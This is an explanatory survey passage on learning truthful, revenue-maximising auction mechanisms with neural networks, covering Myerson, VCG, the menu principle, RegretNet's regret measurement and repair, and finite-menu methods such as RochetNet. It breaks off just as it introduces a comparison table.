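# Learning truthful and utility-maximising mechanisms without discretising the outcome space

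## Truthful mechanisms, menus and the classical designs

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with choosing rules for people whose preferences are private. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's reports of what they want into an outcome and a payment for each person. Auctions are the most familiar example. The designer, who sets the rules, is usually a seller who wants revenue and sometimes a public body that wants goods to reach the people who value them most. In both cases, people will misreport their preferences if doing so gets them a better deal. A mechanism is truthful if misreporting never gets anyone a better deal.

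Economists have known the revenue-maximising mechanism for a single good since 1981. The best mechanism for several goods is mostly unknown, and since about 2019 computer scientists have trained neural networks to search for good ones. Most of the networks that guarantee truthfulness offer each bidder a finite list of outcomes with prices, and this list can grow exponentially with the number of goods. A newer group of methods instead prices every point in a continuous space of outcomes. These methods still rest on classical theory, most of which a reader can check by hand with one good and one or two bidders.

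### The model

Suppose a designer has m goods and faces n bidders. Bidder i's type, tᵢ, is a list of m numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the most the bidder would pay for one of the goods. Only the bidder knows it. Values are additive, so a pair of goods is worth the sum of their separate values. The bidder's outcome, xᵢ, is a list of the probabilities of receiving each good. If any of these probabilities lies strictly between 0 and 1, the outcome is a lottery. Allowing lotteries expands a bidder's outcome space from the 2ᵐ corners of an m-dimensional cube to the whole cube.

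A bidder's utility is its value for the outcome minus its payment pᵢ:

uᵢ = tᵢ₁xᵢ₁ + … + tᵢₘxᵢₘ − pᵢ

A bidder of type (0.8, 0.3) who pays 0.7 for the outcome (1, 0.5) therefore gets utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.25. *Learning Truthful Mechanisms without Discretization* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this model for TEDI, its method for learning prices over a continuous outcome space. The formula assumes risk neutrality, so a half chance of getting a good is worth half as much as the good itself. *The Root of Revenue Continuity* (2025) points out that the probabilities can equally be read as fractions of a divisible good. If only one copy of each good exists, the bidders' probabilities of getting it can sum to at most 1, a condition called unit supply.

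The designer cannot see types and knows only their distribution, so it looks for the mechanism that does best on average over that distribution. *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence* (Brustle, Cai and Daskalakis, 2020) explains that no mechanism can guarantee meaningful revenue without some information about what bidders might pay. In practice, designers estimate the distribution from market research or earlier auctions, and their errors carry over into the mechanism.

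Truthfulness now has an exact definition. Fix the reports of everyone except bidder i, and write x(t) and p(t) for the outcome and payment that follow when bidder i reports t. The mechanism is truthful if, for every true type t, every other report t′ and every choice of the others' reports,

t · x(t) − p(t) ≥ t · x(t′) − p(t′),

where the dot means "multiply good by good and add up". The technical name is dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, or DSIC. Curry, Fan and colleagues, in *Automated Mechanism Design*, set it beside a weaker condition, Bayesian incentive compatibility, under which a true report need only be best on average, and only when the other bidders are truthful too. A mechanism is individually rational if a truthful bidder's utility never falls below zero, which is what the bidder would get by staying out. Revenue is the sum of the payments. Welfare is the sum of the bidders'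 values for what they receive; payments drop out of it because they only move money from bidder to designer.

The revelation principle, which Myerson (1981) uses in *Optimal Auction Design* to make his problem manageable, shows that a designer loses nothing by asking bidders directly for their types. If bidders in an auction shade their bids in some predictable way, the designer can replace it with a mechanism that asks for types, works out the bid each type would have made in the old auction, and enters that bid on the bidder's behalf. Everyone ends up with the same goods and payments. A bidder who could gain on average by misreporting to the new mechanism could already have gained by bidding differently in the old one. The new mechanism is truthful in the strict sense if each old bid was best whatever the others did, but only Bayesian incentive compatible if the old bids were best only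 on average, given how the others were expected to bid. When bidders with independent values compete for a single good, requiring strict truthfulness does not reduce revenue, because the optimal auction is already strictly truthful. With several goods, the requirement can reduce revenue below the optimum, as Brustle and colleagues note.

### One good: VCG and Myerson

To maximise welfare, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. It charges each bidder the loss that its presence causes to the others. With one good, this is the second-price auction. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gives an example with sealed bids of 18, 21 and 24. The bidder at 24 wins and pays 21, because without that bidder the good would have gone to the one at 21. In a first-price auction, the winner would pay its own bid of 24 and would have done better to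 bid 22.

To see why VCG is truthful, let W be the highest total value that the other bidders could reach without bidder i. Bidder i pays W minus the value the others actually get, so its utility is the total value of all bidders, including itself, minus W. Its report has no influence on W, so bidder i does best when the total value is as high as possible, and VCG maximises that total if bidder i reports its true type. Utility cannot be negative, since adding a bidder never lowers the best total. VCG needs no knowledge of the distribution, an advantage that Conitzer and Sandholm stress in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*. When values are additive and no constraint links the goods, VCG amounts to a separate second-price auction for each good.

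Roughgarden (2016), in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, describes revenue as a side effect of welfare-maximising auctions, and it can be zero. With one bidder whose value is uniform on [0, 1], VCG gives the good away, because the bidder's winning imposes no loss on anyone else. Expected welfare is 1/2 and revenue is 0. If the designer instead posts a price r, the bidder buys with probability 1 − r, so expected revenue is r(1 − r). The best price is 1/2, which earns 1/4. Expected welfare falls to 3/8, because the good goes unsold half the time, when the bidder's value averages 1/4.

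With two such bidders, the second-price auction's revenue is the lower of the two values, 1/3 on average, and its welfare is the higher, 2/3 on average. If the designer adds a reserve, a minimum price R, expected revenue becomes (1 + 3R² − 4R³)/3, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham derive in *Optimal Auctions*. This peaks at 5/12 when R = 1/2. That reserve changes revenue in two cases. Half the time, exactly one bidder is above 1/2, and the reserve raises the winner's average payment from 1/4 to 1/2, which adds 1/8 to expected revenue. A quarter of the time, both are below 1/2, and the designer loses a sale that would have brought 1/6 on average, which subtracts 1/24. The net gain is 1/12, while welfare falls from 2/3 to 7/12.

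Why 1/2, and is there anything better than a second-price auction with a reserve? Myerson's answer works with marginal revenue. Consider a designer who sells to one bidder at price r and thinks about lowering it slightly. Each extra sale brings in r, but all the higher types, a fraction 1 − F(r) of the total, now pay a little less. Per extra sale the net effect is

r − (1 − F(r)) / f(r),

where F(r) is the probability that the value is below r and f is its density. Economists call this quantity the virtual value of type r. For the uniform distribution on [0, 1] it is 2r − 1, which turns negative below 1/2. Myerson proved that a feasible auction that leaves the lowest types with zero utility earns, on average, exactly the virtual value of whoever wins. In the one-bidder example the average of 2t − 1 over types above 1/2, counting the others as zero, is indeed 1/4.

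If the virtual value rises with the value, the optimal auction follows directly. The seller gives the good to the bidder with the highest virtual value if that is positive, keeps it otherwise, and charges the winner the lowest report with which it would still have won. Where the virtual value does not rise steadily, Myerson flattens it first. When all bidders share one distribution, this is the second-price auction with a reserve, and the best reserve does not depend on the number of bidders. When the distributions differ, the good can go to a bidder who values it less. Suppose bidder A's value is uniform on [0, 1] and bidder B's on [0, 2], so that their virtual values are 2t − 1 and 2t − 2. If A's value is 0.9 and B's is 1.3, the virtual values are 0.8 and 0.6, and A wins at a price of 0.8. The handicap on B discourages its high types from reporting low values.

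### The menu principle

In the second-price auction with a highest rival bid of 21, a bidder can either get nothing and pay 0 or get the good and pay 21. Its report selects one of these options but does not change them. A bidder's menu is the set of options it can reach by varying its report while everyone else's reports stay fixed.

Peter Hammond showed in 1979 that this picture covers every truthful mechanism. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) states his theorem in general form: a mechanism is truthful exactly when each bidder always receives its best option from its menu. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, give a short proof for mechanisms that match applicants to institutions, and it applies unchanged to auctions. The bidder can get every option on its menu by making some report, so if it preferred one of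 them to what its true report brings, it would gain by misreporting, which truthfulness rules out. Conversely, if the bidder always receives its favourite option, no report can beat the true one, because every report leads to an option on the menu.

A designer can therefore write any menu for each bidder, as long as the prices depend only on the others' reports, and give the bidder the option that is best for its reported type. The resulting mechanism is truthful, so the designer does not have to check every possible lie. Including the option "nothing, for a price of 0" also makes it individually rational. A reserve of 1/2 changes the price of the good to the rival's bid or 1/2, whichever is higher. In the lopsided example above, bidder A's menu offers the good at 0.8.

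If a menu lists the same outcome at two prices, no bidder takes the higher price. A menu is therefore a function that gives each outcome a price, which Ma and colleagues call a pricing rule, and one can always choose it to be convex. However, the principle deals with one bidder at a time, so it does not ensure that the bidders' favourite options are compatible when there is only one copy of each good. In a second-price auction with two bidders, they are compatible because each bidder's price is the other's bid, so at most one of them wants to buy, ties aside.

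### Why several goods are hard

Selling two goods through separate optimal single-good auctions can be suboptimal, even with one bidder whose values are additive. Suppose the bidder's two values are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. Selling each good at 1/2 gives a total expected revenue of 1/2. Selling only the pair, at a price of √(2/3) ≈ 0.816, results in a sale with probability 2/3 and earns 0.544. This is higher because the sum of two values varies less, relative to its size, than each value on its own, so a single price can be closer to what most types would pay. The optimal mechanism offers either good alone at 2/3 and the pair at about 0.862, and earns 0.549.

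Adding lotteries to a menu can also raise revenue. Consider a buyer who values good 1 at 1 or 2 and good 2 at 1 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. The best menu without lotteries has an expected revenue of 2.5. One such menu offers good 1 for 2 and the pair for 4. Revenue rises to 2.625 if the offer of good 1 alone is replaced with a lottery that gives good 1 for certain and good 2 with probability 1/2, at a price of 2.5. Type (2, 1) is just willing to buy the lottery. Types (1, 3) and (2, 3) find it no better than the pair, so they still pay 4 (lowering the pair's price by a cent would break the tie). The half chance of good 2 raises the payment from type (2, 1) by 0.5, but it is too small to draw the other two types away from the pair.

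*Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that some optimal menus need infinitely many lotteries, and that the optimal revenue can fall when the bidder's values rise. The paper also shows that an optimal mechanism can be hard to find even when it is simple. In its hard cases for one bidder, the optimal mechanism sells all the goods together at one of two known prices, but deciding which price earns more is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a difficult combinatorial problem.

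When there is one bidder with independent values, a designer who chooses a simple mechanism loses only a limited share of the optimal revenue. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026) proved in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* that the better of selling every good separately and selling everything as one bundle earns at least 1/2.5, or 40%, of the optimum. They also constructed a case in which it earns only about 46%. For two goods whose values follow the same distribution, they proved that the optimal revenue is at most 1.2785 times the revenue from separate selling, and that this bound is tight. These are worst cases over all distributions, and in the uniform example above separate selling earns 91% of the optimum.

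Exact solutions exist only for special cases. For one bidder with uniform values, theorists have solved the problem for up to six goods. For several bidders, the March 2025 survey by Curry and colleagues lists only one solution besides Myerson's, Yao's 2017 result for values that take only two levels. Liu and colleagues have since extended the two-level case to any number of bidders and goods, when all values follow the same distribution. In November 2026, Okada and Mikami gave the first closed-form solution for several bidders with independent, identically distributed continuous values on several goods, in *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items*, and checked their main theorem in the proof assistant Lean.

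Their auction has two bidders and two goods, with every value uniform on [c, c + 1]. If the designer must sell both goods, the optimum is a modified VCG that subtracts 1/3 from the total value of any outcome that splits the goods between the bidders. A mechanism that adds fixed bonuses or penalties to outcomes in this way is an affine maximiser. Take c = 0, bidder A with values (0.9, 0.2) and bidder B with (0.6, 0.4). Plain VCG sells good 1 to A for 0.6 and good 2 to B for 0.2. Under the modified rule the split scores 1.3 − 1/3 ≈ 0.97, less than A's total of 1.1, so A gets both goods and pays B's total, 1.0. Revenue rises by 0.2 and welfare falls by 0.2. On average the rule earns 637/810 ≈ 0.786 at c = 0, against 2/3 for two second-price auctions. Two second-price auctions with a reserve of 1/2 earn more, 5/6 ≈ 0.833, because the designer may keep the goods. Okada and Mikami solve the problem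 where the designer may keep goods only for c of at least 91/15, about 6, so their theorem does not give the optimal mechanism even for two bidders and two goods with values uniform on [0, 1].

### Computing mechanisms, and two ways to discretise

In 2002, Conitzer and Sandholm proposed automated mechanism design, which uses a computer to find the best mechanism for each specific problem when nobody can derive it by hand. For settings without payments, such as voting, they showed that finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-complete even with two participants, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. If the mechanism may use lotteries, the problem becomes a linear program, because probabilities can vary continuously, and standard software can solve it efficiently. Allowing lotteries also never makes the designer worse off. Myerson had already noted in 1981 that his auction problem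 becomes a linear program when each bidder has finitely many possible types.

For an auction, the program allows each good only k possible values, so types lie on a grid. For every combination of reported types, it has one variable for each bidder's probability of getting each good and one for each bidder's payment. It maximises expected revenue, subject to a truthfulness inequality for every bidder, true type, possible misreport and set of rival reports. Further inequalities keep utilities non-negative and ensure that each good is allocated at most once. The objective and constraints are linear in the variables, so the solution is exactly optimal for the grid.

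The program grows quickly because n bidders, m goods and k values per good make kⁿᵐ type profiles, as *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) notes. Two bidders, two goods and ten values mean 10,000 profiles, 60,000 variables and two million inequalities for truthfulness and participation. Three bidders and three goods mean a billion profiles. A coarser grid makes the program smaller, but rounding reports to it can break both truthfulness and participation. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.1 and the mechanism sells a good at 0.5. A bidder who values the good at 0.46 and reports truthfully is rounded up to 0.5 and pays more than the good is worth to it. It would do better to report 0.44, which rounds down to 0.4. Curry and colleagues describe ways to repair such violations for Bayesian truthfulness with a bounded loss of revenue.

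A designer can discretise a mechanism design problem by putting types on a grid or by listing a finite set of outcomes. The linear program puts types on a grid and leaves outcomes continuous, since its probabilities may take any value from 0 to 1. A finite menu leaves types continuous and stores K options, each with its probabilities and price, from which a bidder of any type picks the best. By the menu principle, the result is exactly truthful for every type, including the 0.46 that fell between grid points. A finite menu can lose revenue or welfare when it lacks an outcome the designer would have wanted to offer. Ten goods have 1,024 subsets, even without lotteries, while pricing each good separately takes only ten numbers.

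Neural networks do not need a grid of types, because they accept any type as input and train on random samples from the type distribution. Their design determines whether they also avoid a list of outcomes and whether they are exactly truthful.

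## Learning the rules directly and penalising misreports

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2019; first posted in 2017, journal version 2024) describes RegretNet, the first general method for learning auctions with neural networks. RegretNet takes the bidders' reports and outputs allocation probabilities and payments directly, so it needs no list of outcomes. However, its design does not rule out profitable misreports, and training can only penalise them.

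### Two networks

With n bidders and m goods, two separate networks each take all nm reported values as input. For each good, the allocation network produces n + 1 scores, one for each bidder and one for the designer keeping the good. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If two bidders have scores of 1 and 0 and the designer's score is 0, the first bidder gets the good with probability 0.58, and the second bidder and the designer each get it with probability 0.21. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the network never allocates more than one unit of each good, even before training.

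The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the value it reported for its outcome. For example, a bidder who reports (0.8, 0.3) and receives (1, 0.5) has a reported value of 0.95, so a fraction of 0.7 gives an expected payment of 0.665. A truthful bidder therefore never pays more than its outcome is worth, so the mechanism is individually rational whatever the network has learned.

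No such safeguard ensures truthfulness. Suppose the designer trained both networks for revenue alone, on samples of true types. The best rule would then give each good to the highest bidder and charge the full reported value, as in a first-price auction. With one good and two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], this earns an average of 2/3 on the training samples, compared with 5/12 for the optimal truthful auction. But real bidders would report less than their true values. A bidder who values the good at 0.8 and faces a rival report of 0.5 would report slightly more than 0.5, still win, and pay almost 0.3 less.

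### Regret and the search for the best lie

That saving is the bidder's regret. For a type profile t, in which the other bidders report t₋ᵢ, the regret of bidder i is

rgtᵢ(t) = max over t′ of [tᵢ · xᵢ(t′, t₋ᵢ) − pᵢ(t′, t₋ᵢ)] − [tᵢ · xᵢ(t) − pᵢ(t)].

The first bracket is the bidder's utility from its best report, and the second is its utility from reporting truthfully. In the first-price example, each bidder's regret averages 1/6 over all type profiles. RegretNet maximises expected revenue subject to every bidder's average regret being zero.

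The best misreport changes as the network learns, so the algorithm has to search for it throughout training. For each sampled type profile and each bidder, it starts from some misreport and, with the network fixed, moves that misreport 25 times in the direction in which the bidder's utility rises fastest. It then holds the misreport fixed and changes the network so that the bidder gains less from misreporting in this way. The algorithm stores the misreport as the starting point for the next pass through the data.

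The remaining question is how heavily to penalise regret. A fixed penalty would let training settle wherever a little more regret brings in just enough revenue to pay for it. Dütting and colleagues therefore use the augmented Lagrangian method, which minimises

−revenue + Σᵢ λᵢ rgtᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σᵢ rgtᵢ)²

on each batch of samples, where revenue and regret are batch averages. Each bidder has its own multiplier λᵢ, and every 100 batches the algorithm raises it by ρ times that bidder's current regret. As long as any regret remains, the multiplier keeps growing. In practice, training raises revenue first and reduces regret later. The problem is not convex, so training may end at a mechanism that is not the best available.

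For one bidder and two goods with uniform values, RegretNet earned revenue of 0.554 with an average regret below 0.001, and its allocation closely matched the known optimum. The best truthful mechanism earns 0.549, and RegretNet could exceed this only because some regret remained. With two bidders and two goods, it earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best auction from a family of affine maximisers. Dütting and colleagues also ran the linear program for two bidders and three goods, with only five possible values per good. It took 69 hours, and rounding the reports led to a regret of 0.019 and gave some truthful bidders negative utility. RegretNet took about nine hours and kept regret below 0.001.

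### What a small average leaves open

*Optimal Auctions Through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2021), a later summary of the work, notes that zero average regret would make a mechanism truthful except on events of probability zero. A small positive average guarantees much less. An average of 0.001 can mean that every type profile has a regret of 0.001, or that one profile in a hundred has a regret of 0.1 and the others have none. The published figure is also averaged over bidders, so it can be small even if one bidder has a strong reason to lie.

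Even a tiny regret can cost the designer a lot of revenue. For the earlier buyer, the best menu offers the pair for 4 and, for 2.5, a lottery that gives good 1 for certain and good 2 with probability one half. Suppose a learned mechanism charges 2.49 for the lottery and still assigns the pair, at 4, to types (1, 3) and (2, 3). Each of these types can gain 0.01 by reporting (2, 1) to get the lottery. Average regret is only 0.005, and revenue on truthful reports is 2.62, but revenue falls to 1.87 if both types misreport.

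Dütting and colleagues prove that, with enough training samples, average regret on the sample is close to average regret over the whole distribution. The theorem covers only averages, and it assumes that the sample regret uses the best misreport for each type profile. In practice, it uses the best misreport that a search finds. A bidder's utility can have many local peaks as its report varies, and a hill-climbing search may stop at a low one. The true maximum is at least as high as the peak found, so measured regret is a lower bound on true regret.

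How far estimated regret falls below true regret depends on how thoroughly the test searches for profitable misreports. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares the test procedures for RegretNet and several successors. RegretNet's test starts from 1,000 random misreports and takes 2,000 steps from each. ALGnet, which treats training as a game between the designer and a misreporter, uses 300 starts and 300 much smaller steps. RegretFormer, which builds the network from attention layers, uses one start.

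You et al. first change the report on one good at a time and try 1,000 values for each, which takes little compute because the work grows in proportion to the number of goods. The best of these single-good misreports gives a lower bound on regret. They then start the uphill search from these misreports, separately and combined, and for RegretFormer they add 240 randomised starting points. On small ALGnet auctions, where they could also try every misreport on a grid, the two methods gave almost identical results.

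With three bidders and ten goods, RegretNet's regret stayed at 0.0016 under a stronger search for profitable misreports, and its revenue was 5.54, compared with 5.31 from a separate optimal auction for each good. ALGnet's regret in the same setting rose from 0.0016 to 0.0047. The published search had missed even the best misreport of a single good's value, which alone gains 0.0022.

RegretFormer's regret rose about 70-fold, from 0.005 to 0.366. Its revenue of 6.18, which had looked like a large improvement on RegretNet, is what it would earn if bidders told the truth. Ten goods are worth at most 7.5 in total to three such bidders on average, so truthful bidders would keep at most 0.44 each, and a gain of 0.366 from lying would raise their utility by more than 80%. Even these new estimates of regret are lower bounds, since a better search might find more profitable lies.

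### Adding goods

Bidders can misreport in more ways when there are more goods. Ma and colleagues adapted RegretNet, with minimal changes, to goods that the designer can copy, and trained it for three bidders with values uniform on [0, 1]. The designer maximises profit, which is payments minus production costs. In one setting, the first copy of each good costs 1 and further copies are free, while in the other every copy costs 0.5.

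| Costs | Goods | RegretNet's profit | Measured regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per good, copies free | 10 | 1.91 | 0.041 |
| 1 per good, copies free | 20 | 5.06 | 0.204 |
| 1 per good, copies free | 30 | 9.30 | 0.308 |
| 0.5 per copy | 10 | 2.19 | 0.285 |
| 0.5 per copy | 20 | 2.95 | 0.366 |
| 0.5 per copy | 30 | 0.48 | 0.076 |

In the first setting, profit and regret rise together, so the profit figures are a poor guide to what the designer would earn from self-interested bidders. The second setting has a benchmark that can be calculated by hand. If a copy costs 0.5, the best price for a good sold separately is 0.75. Each bidder pays it with probability 1/4, which gives a profit of 1/16 per bidder and good, or 1.875, 3.75 and 5.625 for 10, 20 and 30 goods. RegretNet beats this benchmark only at 10 goods, where its regret is large. At 30 goods its regret is lower, but it earns less than a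 tenth of the benchmark.

Ma and colleagues tuned RegretNet extensively and kept the best run. They conjecture that it fails because the search for the best misreport has as many dimensions as there are goods, and maximising a non-concave function in many dimensions is unstable. They did not test this explanation. It fits the difficulties You and colleagues describe, but the number of goods is unlikely to be the whole cause, because RegretNet's regret was 0.0016 in the ordinary ten-good auction above and is at least 25 times as high here, with the same numbers of bidders and goods.

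### Looking inside a trained network

In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of regret inside CITransNet, a successor of RegretNet that also takes in public information about the bidders and goods. Their main example had two bidders and five goods. At one layer, the network represents each pair of bidder and good by 64 numbers. These are hard to interpret one by one, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the 64 numbers as a combination of at most 32 features from a set of 512. Feeding the re-expressed numbers back into CITransNet changed its payments by only 0.0005 on average.

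Kong and colleagues then scaled one feature at a time, from switching it off to doubling it. For 165 features, an outcome such as revenue, welfare or the share of its value that a bidder pays moved steadily in one direction. They searched again for the best misreports at each setting. Strengthening a feature clearly raised measured regret for 26 of the 165 and clearly lowered it for 17. The largest effects came from features linked to bidders' utility and payment shares, and doubling one of these raised average regret by 0.033.

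In this network, the incentive to lie is most sensitive to the features that determine how much of its value a bidder keeps. The audit relies on the same kind of search as other regret measurements, so it can also miss profitable lies. Kong and colleagues suggest adjusting such features to balance revenue against regret, but have not yet built a mechanism that way.

### Certifying regret and repairing mechanisms

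Certifying regret requires a proof that no misreport is better than the best one found. In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) credit a 2020 paper by Michael Curry and three co-authors with first using integer programming for this purpose. The method works for networks whose units output the larger of zero and their input. Each unit has two linear pieces, and a yes-or-no variable records which one applies. Fixing all these variables makes the whole network linear, so a solver can search every misreport and return the best one, with a proof that none is better.

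RegretNet's units are curved, so the 2020 paper had to replace them with piecewise-linear ones. Each certificate covers only one type profile. The method suits only small networks, because each extra unit doubles the possible combinations of linear pieces.

Another option is to accept some regret and convert the mechanism into a truthful one. With a single bidder this is easy. The designer takes every option that the network can produce, cuts all prices by a small percentage η and lets the bidder choose. By the menu principle, the result is exactly truthful. The cut also protects revenue, because it makes expensive options cheaper by a larger amount. Before the cut, a bidder of type t could gain at most its regret r(t) by switching from its intended option, at price p, to another at price p′. The cut changes that gain by η(p′ − p), so the bidder switches only if

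p′ ≥ p − r(t)/η.

Average revenue is therefore at least (1 − η)(R − r/η), where R is the original revenue on truthful reports and r is the average regret. In the lottery example, a 1% cut brings types (1, 3) and (2, 3) back to the pair, and revenue recovers from 1.87 to 2.60. For RegretNet with one bidder and two goods, where You and colleagues measured a regret of 0.00023, a 2% cut guarantees revenue of 0.53, or 97% of the optimum, if the measured regret is accurate.

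The same conversion works for several bidders if the designer can make unlimited copies, because each bidder can then choose from its own discounted menu. Under unit supply, however, two bidders may choose the same good. The survey by Curry and colleagues covers conversions that avoid this problem for Bayesian truthfulness. In the usual construction, the designer hides a bidder's report among random types drawn from the same distribution. It then draws a second group of types from that distribution, each representing the outcome and slightly reduced payment that the type would get on average in the old mechanism. A VCG auction matches the first group to the second, and the bidder enters the old mechanism under the type it is matched with. Under VCG, truthful reporting is the bidder's best choice. Because both groups have the same distribution, the other bidders face the same spread of reports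 as before. The loss of revenue shrinks with the regret.

This construction values each place in the original mechanism by averaging over the other bidders' types, so the new mechanism is truthful only on average over those types. The construction does not guarantee dominant-strategy truthfulness, even if the original mechanism was close to it. It appears to be unsettled whether a general conversion to dominant-strategy truthfulness exists for several bidders and several goods with a similar bound on lost revenue.

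Guo and colleagues can repair a learned auction for one good so that it is exactly truthful. A deterministic single-good auction can be truthful only if a winner who raises its report still wins, and it is truthful if the winner also pays the lowest report that would have won. They therefore train RegretNet's two networks on one good, discard the payment network and compute payments from the allocation. An integer program checks whether any bidder can lose the good by reporting more. If one can, a second program finds the highest report at which that bidder would lose, and they raise the bidder's price to that level. The repair can only take the good away from a winner, so it never gives the good to two bidders. With several goods, the same repair could give one good to two bidders, because a bidder who faces a higher price for one good may turn to another that a rival already has.

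Guo and colleagues tested this fully truthful RegretNet on bidders whose values are correlated, so one bidder's report gives information about what another would pay. Every trained network passed the check without repair. The table gives the average percentage by which each method's revenue falls short of an upper bound, which may be out of reach for any truthful auction. The two simple baselines are a second-price auction with the best reserve and Myerson's auction run as if values were independent.

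| Bidders | Truthful RegretNet | Second-price with reserve | Myerson, ignoring correlation | Guo and colleagues' own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.87 |

RegretNet beats the simple auctions when there are two or three bidders but loses to them when there are four or five. Guo and colleagues argue that the original RegretNet is a poor benchmark for truthful auctions because its violations of truthfulness inflate its revenue. Some of its published revenue figures for several bidders and goods also exceed a certified upper bound on what a truthful auction can earn.

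The comparison puts RegretNet at some disadvantage. Guo and colleagues gave it the same 20,000 training steps as their own method, although it has two larger networks to train, and they did little tuning. Their method trains a small network to imitate a version of Myerson's rule that accounts for correlation. It needs the exact distribution of values, while RegretNet needs only samples. Guarantees were also slow to obtain, as checking a single RegretNet allocation with five bidders and one good took 21 to 100 minutes.

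## Finite menus and the revenue they lose

With one bidder, the menu principle lets a network avoid regret entirely by learning a menu instead of a rule for allocations and payments. Dütting and colleagues used this idea in RochetNet, which they described in the same paper as RegretNet. *Automated Mechanism Design via Neural Networks* (Shen, Tang and Zuo, 2018) presented a nearly identical method, MenuNet.

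### Learning a list of options

Both networks store K options, each with m probabilities and a price, so training adjusts K(m + 1) numbers. They also keep a fixed option of nothing for a price of 0. If xₖ and pₖ are the probabilities and price of option k, a bidder of type t gets utility

u(t) = max(0, x₁ · t − p₁, …, x_K · t − p_K).

Each option contributes one linear function of the type, and the bidder's utility is the maximum of these functions, so it is convex. RochetNet is named after a theorem that Jean-Charles Rochet published in 1987. It states that, with one bidder, a non-negative utility function comes from a truthful and individually rational mechanism exactly when it is convex, never falls as a value rises, and never rises by more than the value does. The slope of the utility function in the direction of a good is the probability of receiving that good. For example, if a designer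 sells one good at a price of 1/2, utility is zero up to a value of 1/2 and then rises with slope 1.

A finite menu therefore gives a utility function made of at most K + 1 linear pieces. If the optimal utility function is curved, a finite menu can only approximate it, which loses revenue or welfare. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022), which extends finite lists to several bidders, points out that MenuNet and RochetNet are truthful for any setting of their parameters.

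Training needs one adjustment because a bidder's exact choice changes abruptly with price. Suppose the menu sells one good at price p = 0.5 and a sampled bidder values it at 0.8. Revenue from this bidder rises one for one with p until p passes 0.8, then drops to 0. The slope of revenue with respect to p is 1 for every type that buys and 0 for every type that does not. An algorithm that follows these slopes would keep raising the price, because the slopes don't reflect lost sales.

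Both methods solve this with a softened choice. During training, the bidder takes option k with a probability proportional to e^(βuₖ), where uₖ is its utility from that option and β controls how strongly it favours the best one. With one good, a bidder of type t buys with probability

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(t − p))).

A type that buys with probability s at price p has expected payment ps, whose slope in p is s − βps(1 − s). The second term is the revenue lost because a higher price makes types with values near p less likely to buy. For values uniform on [0, 1] and a large β, the average slope is close to (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, which is zero at the optimal price, p = 1/2.

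Once training ends, the bidder takes its exact best option, so the softening affects only which menu the algorithm finds. *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* (2023) proves that the gap between softened and exact revenue shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to β. Dütting and colleagues used β = 1,000 and a menu of 1,000 options. In five settings with two goods and a known optimum, RochetNet came within about 0.05% of the optimal revenue, and each run took less than ten minutes.

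MenuNet, by Shen and colleagues, computes expected revenue by putting types on a grid and weighting each grid point by its probability, whereas Dütting and colleagues train on random samples of types. The grid matters only for training, since any type can choose from the finished menu. MenuNet also keeps the bidder's choice in a separate network, which a designer could replace with a model of how real customers behave. The guarantee of truthfulness would then no longer apply, because it depends on bidders picking their best option.

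With a list, the designer can also fix the number of options in advance. Shen and colleagues used this to study the case of two goods with independent values uniform on [0, 1]. The table gives the best menu of each length.

| Options besides "nothing" | Best menu | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the pair at 0.816 | 0.5443 |
| 2 | good 1 at 2/3, the pair at 5/6 | 0.5463 |
| 3 | either good at 2/3, the pair at 0.862 | 0.5492 |

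The two-option menu treats the goods differently even though their values have the same distribution. MenuNet produced this menu first, and Shen and colleagues later proved that it is optimal among two-option menus. If the menu had to be symmetric, a second option would add no revenue and the designer would sell only the pair. The single-option menu already earns 99% of the optimal revenue.

They used the same approach for correlated values. In one case, types are spread evenly over the triangle where half the value of good 1 plus the value of good 2 is at most 1. The optimal menu offers both goods for about 0.862, or a lottery for 2/3 that gives good 2 for certain and good 1 with probability 1/2. Without the lottery, revenue falls by only 0.14%.

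### Goods worth 0 or 1

Ma and colleagues motivate TEDI with an example in which a short list does badly. A bidder values each of m goods at 0 or 1, with equal chance and independently. Selling each good at a price of 1 is optimal. The bidder buys the goods it values and pays their full value, m/2 on average, and no individually rational mechanism can collect more than that. (At a price of exactly 1 the bidder is indifferent, so in practice the designer would charge slightly less.)

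A list has to contain all 2ᵐ bundles to earn this much. The designer must collect the full value from every type, including the type that values exactly the goods in some set S. That type pays its full value only if its option gives it every good in S for certain. Suppose the option also gave it some chance of another good. A type that values this good as well as those in S could then take the same option and keep a surplus, so the designer would no longer collect that type's full value. Each type therefore needs an option of its own. By contrast, the pricing rule

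price(x) = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ

needs only m numbers, one price per good.

The next table compares the average revenue of the learned menus with that of two simple benchmarks. TEDI-Discrete is a version of TEDI that offers a finite list of outcomes.

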